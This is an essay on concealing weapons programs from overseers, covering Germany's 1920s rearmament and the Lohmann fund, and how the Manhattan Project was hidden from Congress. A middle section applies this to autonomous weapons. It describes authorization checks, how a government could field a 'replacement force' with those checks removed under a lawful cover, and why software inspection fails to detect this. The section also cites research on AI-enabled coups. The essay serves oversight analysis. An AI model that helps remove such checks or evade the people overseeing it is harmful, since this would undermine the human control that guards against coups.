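# Hiding weapons programs from legislatures, auditors and foreign intelligence: the historical record and what it implies for automated forces

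## What it means to hide a weapons program, and from whom

A hidden weapons program is an effort to develop, build or stockpile arms that a government conceals from people whose job is to know about it. All armed forces keep secrets, but most are details. A legislature that never learns a missile's exact range still knows it is paying for the missile. Over the past century, both democracies and dictatorships have hidden whole programs from their own parliaments, from inspectors or from other states, in war and in peace.

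Legislatures, auditors and foreign intelligence services all try to find hidden weapons programs. All three can be called "overseers", although a foreign service, unlike the other two, usually has no legal right to ask about them.

### How each overseer learns of weapons

A legislature learns of weapons mainly because the executive must ask it for money. Each year it votes on appropriations, which permit spending of set sums for set purposes. Before the vote, its members question officials at hearings, request written reports, and visit bases and factories. A program can escape this scrutiny because nearly all of the information comes from the department being examined, and because the sums are huge. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for a single year, under broad headings such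 as personnel, operations, procurement and research. A secret project costing $100 million would be less than one ten-thousandth of that.

Part of the money may also be in a black budget, which is spending whose purpose, and sometimes amount, the government leaves out of its published accounts. Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, explained the American version to members of Congress. Much of it pays for intelligence work, and much of the rest pays for special access programs, which are classified programs with tighter access rules than ordinary secrets and their own rules for reporting to Congress. Federal law (*10 USC 119*) requires the secretary of defense to send the defense committees a yearly report that gives the total budget request for these programs and, for each one, a short description, its milestones and its past cost. So a few legislators may know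 of a weapon while their colleagues vote to fund it without knowing about it.

Auditors start from records. National audit offices compare a ministry's accounts with its contracts, receipts and payrolls, then count what the money bought. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear industries, does much the same with uranium and plutonium. Its system of accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, is meant to check that no nuclear material goes to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the routine. A state declares how much material it has and where, and inspectors then measure it on site, compare buildings with their declared layouts and keep the facilities under surveillance. A physical count is hard to dispute, but it starts from what the state has declared, and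 Baker found that the older safeguards system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

Foreign intelligence services work without the target's help. They photograph sites from satellites, intercept communications, study trade data for odd purchases, recruit agents inside the program and question defectors. Some nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on these methods alone for verification, with each side counting the other's missiles from space. But a photograph of a building does not show what people do inside it, so analysts have to infer it. They can miss a program that exists or report one that does not, as American and British intelligence did over Iraq in 2003.

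Legislatures, auditors and foreign intelligence services look at different things from different places, so a method that hides a program from one often fails against another. Moving money to an unremarkable budget heading misleads a legislature but does not change what satellites can photograph. A roof blocks a satellite's view but not that of an inspector inside the building. Governments also have more power over some of these observers than others. They can keep their own legislators out by denying them security clearances, but this does not stop a spy who already works on the program. Soviet agents inside the American atomic bomb project were reporting on it when most members of Congress had never heard of it.

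One overseer can discover a weapons program without the others finding out. Baker notes that IAEA inspectors receive tips about suspect sites from national intelligence agencies, but the agencies give them voluntarily. A service with an agent in a foreign laboratory has a strong reason to say nothing, since a public accusation could expose the agent.

### Existence, purpose and extent

A government can hide three different things about a program:

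- **Existence**, that there is a program at all. The wartime United States hid the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, from most of Congress.
- **Purpose**, what the program is for. The Soviet Union presented institutes that worked on biological weapons as civilian pharmaceutical research.
- **Extent**, how large or capable it is. Germany in the 1920s had an army that everyone knew about, and hid the weapons it held beyond the treaty limit.

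Concealing existence is the hardest of these, because every visible trace must be explained or kept out of sight. Concealing purpose is easier where the program has a good cover, meaning a legitimate activity or budget heading that explains what outsiders can see. Some technologies have ordinary uses that provide this cover. War on the Rocks gives the example of a fermenter, a heated tank for growing microbes, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A silo for a long-range missile is a large fixed structure with no such everyday use, and satellites find it easily. An overseer who finds a fermenter learns very little about its purpose without getting inside the plant or finding out what its staff intend.

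Cover hides a program from outsiders, but anyone inside it may talk. Programs usually reduce this risk through compartmentalization, which means giving each participant only the part of a secret needed for the job. A machinist may cut a component for years without knowing what it fits into. This limits what a single defector can give away, and it lets a program employ thousands of people while very few of them understand it. Workers can still notice that their workplace is odd, however, and compartmentalization can keep out auditors and legislators as effectively as spies.

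### The signals a program gives off

A signal is anything an overseer could observe that points to a hidden program. Signals come in eight broad kinds.

| Kind | What an overseer might observe | Who is well placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A budget line with no clear purpose, a payment that matches no contract | Legislature, auditor |
| People | Specialists who stop publishing, or move to a remote town | Foreign service |
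| Materials | Purchases of metals, chemicals or machine tools beyond the stated need | Auditor, foreign service |
| Sites | New buildings, fences, power lines | Foreign service, visiting legislators |
| Tests | An explosion, a missile flight | Foreign service |
| Communications | Intercepted orders or discussions | Foreign service |
| Accidents | A fire, a crash, an unexplained outbreak of disease | Local people and reporters first, then anyone |
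| Testimony | A defector, a whistleblower, an official answering questions | Any of the three |

*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a study edited by an industrial engineer at Columbia University, makes the classic argument that such signals add up to reliable detection. Melman assumed a treaty banning major weapons and asked whether a country could secretly make long-range missiles. It would need 200 to 400 of them to devastate a large country. Each would take about 400,000 hours of labor, including the labor in materials and components, for a total of 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Each missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, some of which only a few factories could make. The country would have to hide this work at many points at once, while inspectors would need to detect it at only a few.

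Melman added that inspection methods reinforce each other because they fail in different ways. A nuclear explosion produces sound, shock waves through the earth, light and radioactivity, and masking one does not mask the others.

The argument depends on inspectors being able to investigate what they find. Melman's inspectors had wide access, and he called their ability to follow up suspicious evidence essential to any method. A legislative committee that notices a strange budget line and cannot get an answer about it has only grounds for suspicion. The arithmetic also depends on the weapon being big and its parts distinctive, and the book itself contains an exception in the missile's guidance computer. Missile gyroscopes needed machine tools of a precision then almost unknown, which gave inspectors an obvious place to look. But guidance computers used the same kinds of components as office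 computers, and any well-stocked radio supplier sold them, so an inventory of the shop would not show which parts were for missiles. In 1958 the rest of the missile was still easy to spot.

### A weapon with a check and a weapon without one

Computing is now central to autonomous weapons, which the US Department of Defense defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. An authorization check is a built-in requirement that one or more designated people approve before such a weapon may use force.

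The case for building a check on orders into automated forces is partly political. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or seize a parliament, but a machine that simply obeys would carry out the order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to take over a state, therefore proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Among other measures, it suggests requiring several high-ranking officials to approve orders, perhaps with a judicial veto.

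Such a rule restrains only the weapons it is built into. People who build a new weapon can leave out the authorization check, and people who maintain an existing one may be able to remove it. They could then produce a replacement force, meaning an automated force built or modified to work without the authorization checks that bind the existing one. The safeguard therefore depends partly on whether somebody would notice this work early enough to act.

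Forethought argues that secrecy is "virtually impossible" today because raising a significant military force takes many people a long time, but that AI able to design and manufacture weapons without human workers would remove that obstacle. The claim about AI is a forecast. Forethought's view of secrecy today is most convincing for the private army it has in mind. States control their own secrecy laws and have been able to hide a good deal more. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union went on developing them behind civilian laboratories for close to two decades.

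In the United States, the check is also less firmly established than the phrase "human control" suggests. Pentagon policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people can exercise by deciding when and where to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. Senior officials must approve most such systems before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The review covers a type of weapon rather than its use, which an authorization check would require someone to approve.

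Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them under human approval. One example it gives is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A replacement force built from such weapons might not require a new factory.

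Legislators have begun to write some of this policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require means for operators to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and records of how the weapons selected their targets. The House committee's version was less extensive.

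A law requiring human approval of a drone's targets does not make a breach visible, because the drone has the same camera, computer, radio and warhead whether or not it waits for approval. The only difference is in the program, which finds a target and either sends a request to the designated people and waits for their approval, or skips the wait. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, contrasts this with uranium enrichment, which needs halls of centrifuges, and observes that lethal autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that otherwise works by remote control.

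Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, gives two reasons why inspecting a weapon's software fails as a method of verification. Armed forces would regard the inspection as far too intrusive, because the code that runs a weapon is among the things they most want to protect from an enemy. And even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could load a different version soon after they left. Inspectors who count missiles can be fairly sure that most of them will still be there a few days later, but they would have no such assurance about software.

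Altmann proposes checking attacks afterwards. Each side would record every attack and lodge a digital fingerprint of the record with an international body, which could later ask for the original and confirm that nobody had altered it. This suits a treaty between states that expect to deal with each other for years. It is much less useful to a parliament worried about its own government, because the first unapproved attack may be the one that matters. Some evidence can emerge earlier or by other routes, and Kallenborn lists intercepted orders and the examination of captured drones. But inspecting the weapon from outside will not settle the question.

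A government could build a replacement force without hiding its existence. The drones could be listed in the budget as drones, built in a known factory and parked openly on an airfield, with a lawful program as their cover. The government would have to hide their purpose, which is to fire without the approval other drones need. Earlier programs with good cover are therefore the closest precedents, and they can be compared with a replacement force and with one another by asking four questions.

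1. What did the government hide: the program's existence, its purpose or its extent?
2. From whom did it hide this: its legislature, its auditors or foreign intelligence services?
3. For how long did the secret hold against each of them?
4. What revealed it?

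## Germany's secret rearmament and the Lohmann affair, 1919–1928

Germany after the First World War was a parliamentary republic whose armed forces hid weapons from both foreign inspectors and their own parliament. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000. It banned tanks, military aircraft, poison gas and submarines, and capped the number of guns and warships. Officers who broke these limits had to deceive the Allied governments that had imposed them. They also had to deceive the Reichstag, the elected parliament, because many of its members opposed secret arming and its debates were public.

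### Foreign inspection and the move abroad

The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, with several hundred officers at its height, began work in January 1920. Separate commissions covered the navy and aircraft. Germany declared its stocks and arms factories, and the inspectors visited them and watched workers destroy the surplus. This eliminated most of the wartime arsenal, including tens of thousands of guns. Undeclared weapons were much harder to find, partly because German liaison officers accompanied the inspectors and often knew in advance which sites the inspectors would visit.

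Inspectors saw through some of the deception. The Nuremberg trial transcripts at Harvard Law School record a farewell, apparently by an Allied inspector, who told the Germans "You have not said a single true word" and thanked them for lying so cleverly. The naval captain Schuessler (1937) later described the evasion with pride in *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*. In his preface, which the French history site PHDN (1945) reproduces from the trial record, he credited soldiers and technicians with laying the basis for later rearmament while the navy built up its permitted 15,000 men.

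Inspections largely stopped in 1923, after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. When they resumed in September 1924, the commission reported so many breaches that the Allies postponed withdrawing their troops from Cologne. But the Allies wanted a settlement with Germany more than strict enforcement, so they left Cologne a year later and closed the commission on 31 January 1927. The League of Nations could then order further investigations but never did.

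The commission's authority also ended at the German border, so the armed forces moved much of the banned work abroad. The army went to the Soviet Union, which wanted German technology and had no duty to admit Allied inspectors. The army ran a flying school there at Lipetsk from 1925, and later a tank school near Kazan and a testing ground for poison gas. The aircraft company Junkers built a factory near Moscow at the army's urging, and other Soviet plants made artillery shells for Germany. The navy placed its submarine work in the Netherlands and Spain.

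### Scheidemann's speech

The Soviet arrangement became public because of a business dispute. Junkers had lost a lot of money on its Moscow factory, and when the defense ministry refused to cover the losses, the company sent Reichstag deputies a memorandum setting out its case. On 3 and 6 December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* described the factory, the work on poison gas and the shipments of shells.

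Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, raised the matter in the Reichstag on 16 December. He described payments to Russia through a front company, officers traveling on false passports and ships that had brought shells from Leningrad to Stettin. He also accused the army of working with right-wing paramilitary groups. Nationalist deputies shouted that he was a traitor and walked out. The Communists attacked him too, because the speech embarrassed Moscow.

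The government of Chancellor Wilhelm Marx lost a vote of confidence the next day by 249 to 171. By the end of January, Marx led a new coalition further to the right, with the same defense minister, Otto Gessler. The schools in the Soviet Union stayed open until 1933. The Allies had already agreed on 12 December, a few days after the *Guardian*'s reports, to withdraw the control commission. Both the Reichstag and the Allies now knew that the program existed, but there was no majority in the Reichstag for ending it and no Allied government willing to do so.

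### Captain Lohmann's fund

The navy's secret money remained hidden for another eight months. Captain Walter Lohmann had controlled it since early 1923. He was a logistics specialist who headed the Naval Transport Division, and the navy's commander, Admiral Paul Behncke, trusted him completely.

The size of Lohmann's secret fund is uncertain. The CIA study *The Lohmann Affair*, based largely on captured naval and cabinet records, puts the proceeds from scrapped warships and submarines at $25 million or more. It adds about $2.5 million from the navy's share of money the Reichstag voted during the Ruhr occupation, and $2.25 million from other sources. Accounts published by the Communist deputy Ernst Schneller in April 1928 total only 19.7 million marks, or about $4.7 million at the exchange rate of the time. They agree with the CIA's figures for the Ruhr money and the other sources, but show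 almost nothing from ship sales. They also have no line for the submarine design bureau that Lohmann subsidized, so they are probably incomplete.

Hardly anyone checked the spending. Lohmann himself chose the fund's only inspector, who could object to faulty bookkeeping but had no authority to question what the money was for. Even the head of the navy did not know about some projects. Gessler wrote in his memoirs that Lohmann's main duty was secrecy, and that Lohmann was to take the blame if something went wrong, in return for an assurance that his honor would be protected. This arrangement shielded his superiors, but it also gave them little reason to ask him questions.

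Much of the money went to militarily sound projects with a civilian cover. Three German shipyards ran the submarine bureau in the Netherlands, which kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy firm. The bureau designed a submarine that Lohmann arranged to have built in Cadiz, Spain. He bought an aircraft company to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. A flying service trained a dozen young naval officers a year. A yacht harbor company developed motor torpedo boats, and a yacht school trained people to crew them.

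Schneller's list shows how closely Lohmann mixed these projects with ordinary business. Its larger items include:

| Recipient | Marks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Phoebus film company | 2.8 million | Patriotic films, and cover for agents abroad |
| Building behind the defense ministry | 1.9 million | Office space |
| Berliner Bankverein | 1.65 million | A bank to pass money to the projects |
| Caspar aircraft company | 1.6 million | Testing aircraft |
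| Berliner Bacon Company | 1.2 million | Profit, and refrigerated ships usable as troop transports |
| Travemünde yacht harbor company | 1.1 million | Motor torpedo boats |
| Hanseatic Yacht School | 1.0 million | Training crews |

Lohmann went into business for several reasons. He wanted his own bank because he feared that a large one, with foreign holdings, might let foreign auditors see his loans. By about 1926 the fund was also running down, and he came to think that profitable companies could pay for the secret ones. Most of these businesses lost money. One tried to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. Lohmann meant the bacon company to take the British breakfast market from the Danes. Admiral Hans Zenker, who had succeeded Behncke, thought this a poor idea, but Lohmann went ahead, and the company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

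### How a film company gave the fund away

Phoebus, then the third-largest film producer in Germany, did the most damage. Lohmann began subsidizing it in 1924 on condition that it make films to stimulate national feeling. He also hoped to use its foreign offices to gather intelligence in countries where Germany was not allowed a naval attaché. One of the directors was a friend of his, and the company paid a monthly salary of 1,000 marks to a woman Lohmann was supporting, who did no work for it. The CIA study found no sign that he took any of the secret money for himself.

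Between 1924 and 1927 Lohmann provided Phoebus with over $2.5 million, although its capital was only about $1 million. In March 1926 he persuaded his superiors to sign a government guarantee for a bank loan of 3 million marks. He told them that Lignose, a maker of raw film, would bear the loss if Phoebus failed to pay. But he had promised Lignose in writing that it would not have to, and had paid one of its officials a "negotiating fee" of $2,500. In 1927 he secretly signed guarantees for two more loans, of 3.5 million and 920,000 marks, in the name of the German state. He later explained that asking for approval might have drawn attention to the first guarantee.

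Kurd Wenkel, a financial writer at the liberal newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt*, was following the decline of the German film industry. Phoebus was in such trouble in 1927 that it held no annual shareholders' meeting and issued no financial report, yet it stayed in business. By mid-July Wenkel suspected that the government was supporting it. He then met Isenburg, a former director who had resigned in disgust the year before and knew about the loans, the guarantees and Lohmann's friend on the payroll. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927.

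Wenkel had found the money but wrongly thought the navy was using it to strengthen the political right. He mentioned a subsidy to a boatyard, but only as help for an industry that might be useful in wartime. He also named the Berliner Bankverein, which had handled most of the secret payments and had private shareholders angry about their losses. No reporter pursued that lead, though one who did could have uncovered most of the weapons projects.

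### Keeping the scandal financial

The cabinet worked to keep the rearmament secret. It suspended Lohmann, pressured the *Tageblatt* to stop the articles by threatening prosecution for treason, and presented the affair as one officer's mismanagement. Marx spoke privately to party leaders to secure their silence. On 13 August the government asked Friedrich Saemisch, president of the national audit office, to investigate, because it hoped to avoid a parliamentary inquiry.

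The government could not keep the Reichstag out altogether, because only the Reichstag could vote the money to pay Lohmann's debts. *German Ministry*, a news cable of 20 January 1928 in Papers Past, reports that Marx caused a sensation there by admitting that subsidies for patriotic films had exhausted secret funds, at a cost of £300,000. This was about $1.5 million, well below the CIA's figure for Phoebus alone. In March the Reichstag's budget committee demanded Saemisch's report. Marx showed the original to the heads of the opposition parties, stressing the need for secrecy, and published a different report on the film company's finances.

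According to the file list in the Bundesarchiv's *Kabinettsbildung*, Gessler submitted his resignation on 4 January 1928, and he left office later that month. Zenker followed in September. Lohmann was never tried, because a trial might have revealed breaches of the treaty. The government retired him on a reduced pension and held him liable for 120,000 marks. He died almost penniless in 1930. After the saleable assets were sold, the state's loss was about 26 million marks, or just over $6 million.

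One deputy, Schneller, raised the real issue when he told the Reichstag, correctly, that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he added that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a capitalist plan to attack the Soviet Union, and the mainstream German press ignored him. The French news agency Havas carried the charge without comment. American embassy officials showed little curiosity about Lohmann's motives in their reports. The CIA study found no record in the German foreign ministry of any British or French inquiry, and judged that both governments had probably chosen to ignore the matter. That is plausible given how they handled the control commission, but the study did not have British or French diplomatic reports to test it.

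### The auditor joins the secret

Saemisch proposed that the secret spending continue under a proper secret budget. Representatives of the defense ministry, the finance ministry and the audit office would monitor it, and a small committee of party leaders would be informed, to give parliament some link to it. The committee resembled the later American practice of briefing a few legislators, but the cabinet removed it from the plan. Under the cabinet's version, ministers would approve the secret spending themselves, and officials from the same three bodies would monitor how the money was used.

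The CIA study, based on the cabinet's records, describes the resulting "Supervisory Commission for the Secret Tasks of the Armed Forces" as a more senior body, made up of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the audit office. It had to approve every clandestine project. Inside the navy, a budget officer who could not start or direct projects took charge of a special "B" budget, funded with money diverted from items in the published budget.

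This worked as a remedy for what Lohmann had done. The study found no further abuse of the powers that secrecy conferred. The remedy also brought the armed forces under firmer civilian control. In October 1928 the army and navy chiefs briefed a new cabinet, led by the Social Democrat Hermann Müller, on their breaches of the treaty, and the cabinet allowed the work to continue. The finance minister, Rudolf Hilferding, was also a Social Democrat. Leading members of Scheidemann's party now shared responsibility for the kind of secret he had exposed in his speech less than two years earlier.

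It did not help the Reichstag. Scherff's outline for an official naval history, *History of the German Navy 1919–1939*, divides the period at the Lohmann affair. In the text PHDN reproduces from the Nuremberg record, the navy had armed until then behind the backs of both the government and the legislature, and from 1928 it armed with the government's "tacit approval, but behind the backs of the legislative bodies". The outline exaggerates the government's earlier ignorance, since Gessler had known of the fund and ministers had signed the first Phoebus guarantee, but its description of parliament's position fits the other evidence.

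The Reichstag's position arguably became worse. The audit office existed to check that the government spent money as parliament had voted, and its president now sat on a commission that approved diverting some of it. He could confirm that a payment had reached the intended secret project, but he could not tell the deputies that the published budget was false, and no other member of the commission had an interest in telling them. The navy's secret spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. Admiral Erich Raeder, who replaced Zenker, testified in the transcripts at Harvard Law School that in 1932 he armed one torpedo boat at a time and then removed its weapons, so that no one could see more than one armed boat at once.

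Public disclosure also became more dangerous. In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser on secret military aviation. A court later sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

The new system therefore gave ministers control over their officers but left parliament as ignorant as before, and it made the program harder to find. Wenkel had discovered the fund because Lohmann ran it badly. A failing company had survived without explanation, and an angry former director talked. Once competent officials approved each project and kept the accounts in order, there were fewer bankruptcies to attract a financial journalist's attention.

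## The Manhattan Project and the United States Congress, 1942–1945

After 1928 the German navy paid for its secret weapons with money that the Reichstag had voted for other things. The United States paid for the first atomic bombs in much the same way, on a far larger scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or about 0.7 percent of the roughly $300 billion the country spent on the war. Most members of Congress did not learn what they had funded until President Harry Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

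### Money from other headings

The first funding was $6,000, which the Army and Navy transferred to buy materials for experiments, according to the government's technical history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, available on Atomic Archive. On 9 October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. Roosevelt also indicated that he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). A month later a scientific committee estimated that separating the necessary uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

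The Top Policy Group, a small group with no legislators, made the main decisions. OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, lists its members as Bush, his colleague James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff.

In a December 1942 letter quoted in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein 2011), Bush asked Roosevelt to decide whether to go from research to full production. Bush put the total cost at $400 million, of which $315 million was still unfunded. He wrote that defending a request for this money before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and recommended that Roosevelt ask Congress in the spring for money to spend at his own discretion. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants.

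Bush also had a reason for avoiding a committee that was unrelated to German spies: he thought that legislators who understood the request might turn it down. Wellerstein found other letters in which Bush doubted that any appropriations committee would see the bomb as a worthwhile gamble rather than science fiction.

For the next year the administration mostly avoided asking Congress for money. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who directed the project, later explained that the War Department gave him money it already had, as he needed it. His account is quoted in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010), a history written for the Defense Department. Most of the money before July 1945 came from the budget headings "Engineer Service, Army", which paid for the Army's construction work, and "Expediting Production", which was meant to help factories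 make munitions faster. Wartime appropriations bills provided money in lump sums with very few separate lines, so only a few members of Congress knew the details of any military spending (Peacefare, 2024).

The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only what Congress has appropriated by law. Congress had appropriated money to expedite production, which gave the project some legal basis. But members could not have told from that heading that the money was paying for a uranium plant.

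### Seven legislators

By early 1944 the project needed more money than the War Department could spare, and officials had to request new funds for the fiscal year beginning that July. In February, Stimson, Marshall and Bush met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. Stimson went through the costs and the construction schedule, Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into war plans, and Bush described the science. According to Groves, the three congressmen approved without reservation and said that the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

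Four senators had a similar briefing in June: the majority and minority leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee that handled military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. The journalist Catie Edmondson recounts in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that one of the four was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he had never heard the word "fission" before the meeting.

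Congress then had 531 members, so these seven made up just over 1 percent of it. They knew the weapon's purpose and agreed to help hide it. The War Department told Rayburn in advance where the requests would appear in the bill. Rayburn passed this on to McCormack and Martin, and the three told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items.

The bill included $800 million for the bomb under "expediting production", a little less than 1 percent of what the country spent on defense that fiscal year. Edmondson searched the records of the floor debates in both chambers and found no questions about the money. In the hearings, members discussed cadet training and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air force. One senator complained on the floor about a provision he thought was unrelated to the military.

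Edmondson first published her findings in the *New York Times* in January 2024. The historian Barton Bernstein objected that scholars had long known most of the story and that her article contained errors; his critique appears in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024). Groves and Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, who controlled the "expediting production" money, both described the same arrangement, so the outline of the story does not depend on her work.

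Patterson's account also shows that some members of Congress outside the seven knew something about the project. In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated 25 February, he reminded Stimson that he and Marshall had testified about it in closed sessions, off the record. They had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in general terms, that a secret project was why the department was asking for so much money. Members of that subcommittee therefore knew that the project existed and roughly where its money was, but not what the project was for.

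In 1947, Senator Millard Tydings recalled that at one such session Marshall asked the committee for a billion dollars and requested that nobody ask what it was for. The members, he said, asked whether a billion would be enough. Tydings may have embellished the story, but it fits Patterson's description of how little resistance the department met.

### Truman and Engel ask questions

Two legislators tried to find out more, and both started by looking for waste. Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated war contracts. In 1943 it came across a huge, unexplained plant near Pasco, Washington: the Hanford works, which was to make plutonium. When Truman asked the plant's managers to testify, Stimson telephoned him on 17 June and asked him to leave the matter alone. Truman agreed. His committee also decided at one point to visit the site, but the War Department refused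 permission.

Truman nevertheless worked out enough of the project's aim to mention it to a constituent, according to Wellerstein, who cites a biography. The department did not brief him when he became vice president in January 1945, although his predecessor, Wallace, had helped to set the project's policy. Twelve days after Roosevelt died and Truman became president, Stimson asked to see him about "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945).

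Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He sat on the House subcommittee on military appropriations and traveled at his own expense to inspect Army sites for wasteful spending. Early in 1944 he insisted on seeing the project at once, but Patterson talked him out of it.

A year later, in February 1945, Patterson needed more money and asked another House subcommittee for permission to move War Department funds into "expediting production". He told its members in closed session that $1.2 billion had already gone into the project, three times Bush's original estimate for the whole bomb. He declined to answer several other questions, and no member objected.

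Engel objected when he heard. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met him in the office of John Taber, a senior Republican on the Appropriations Committee. Patterson described the project in general terms, said that Bush and the country's most capable industrial companies backed it, and told the congressmen that he himself did not know its nature. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the department was buying with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

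Taber and another Republican, Richard Wigglesworth, suggested as a compromise that the department show Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads, housing and industrial buildings. Patterson recommended that Stimson accept, because the House was due to debate the transfer of funds the following Wednesday and he thought the figures would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed that the congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to visit the main sites.

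He also wrote in the memorandum that members were growing restless at the size and cost of the project, and at being told nothing officially about what it was. They were instead hearing about it from their constituents, who passed on rumors of great waste and expensive housing.

Engel threatened to denounce the project as wasteful on the floor of Congress unless he could see Oak Ridge, its uranium site in Tennessee. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), Groves recalled that Stimson took the threat so seriously that he kept other generals waiting while he and Groves spent much of an afternoon composing a reply.

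Roosevelt finally approved a visit but died before it took place, so Truman had to approve it too. Engel and a few colleagues went to Oak Ridge in the spring of 1945. Groves claimed they were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson could find no record of Engel's own opinion, and she advises caution about Groves's account.

### Why the questions stopped

The simplest reason was the war. A member who pressed the matter risked helping the enemy, or at least being accused of it, and Patterson had told the subcommittee that the work was vital to victory and that the president had ordered it. Bush wrote in 1949 that Congress had put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders and those leaders trusted Stimson. Truman's response to the telephone call in 1943 supports this, since he had only Stimson's word that the Pasco plant was important and no evidence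 that it was well run.

Party leadership mattered as much. In Germany, Social Democrats and Communists had exposed secret weapons work because they stood to gain by embarrassing the government. The Roosevelt administration briefed the leaders of both parties, so Engel could not expect his own party's House leader to take up his complaint. Rayburn also intervened with the press. He later told a historian that he once saw one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty. He took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the story never appeared.

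Officials also offered to account for the project after the war. Truman agreed to postpone his inquiry until then, which was easier than abandoning it. The offer was believable because the war would end and a project of this size could not stay hidden forever. But any accounting would come too late to affect the decision to build the bomb.

The department also benefited because Truman and Engel were looking for waste, and an official can answer a question about waste by giving the price of roads and houses. Patterson's breakdown would have given Engel some idea of the project's extent without revealing its purpose. The German cabinet had relied on a similar separation of spending from purpose in the Lohmann affair.

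### Towns, rumors and sermons

Nobody could have hidden the sites themselves. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Atomic Archive's *The Bomb Goes Public* compares the size of its plant, payroll and labor force to that of the American automobile industry. At Oak Ridge, the government took over farmland without telling the governor of Tennessee why, and gave more than 1,000 residents three weeks to leave. The town built there had about 75,000 people. The project also had trouble finding enough workers, and its recruiting spread word of it well beyond the sites.

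Information about the project leaked often. Its declassified official history, cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onward. Security officers also corrected more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless rather than deliberate. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, the form of uranium used in one type of bomb. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

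These leaks did not expose the project, partly because few of the people who talked knew anything important. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the Army compartmentalized the work by splitting up factory blueprints so that no one person could see what a plant was for, having contractors make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and dividing orders for raw materials among several suppliers. A statistical model that estimates the chance of a leak from the number of people involved would need to count the few who understood the project separately from the 130,000 who worked on it.

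Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who first proposed the bomb, told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the weapon by 18 months, because scientists in separate groups could not put their findings together. Groves and his officers disagreed with him about how much restriction was necessary. Szilard's figure is impossible to check, but many of the project's scientists made milder versions of the same complaint.

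### The papers that stopped appearing

The absence of new fission papers from journals was another trace of the project. After the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in late 1938, physicists rapidly published research on it in open journals. Refugee scientists in the United States soon urged their colleagues to stop, for fear of helping Germany. Most American physicists refused at first. In April 1940 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, set up a committee that persuaded most of them to withhold sensitive papers.

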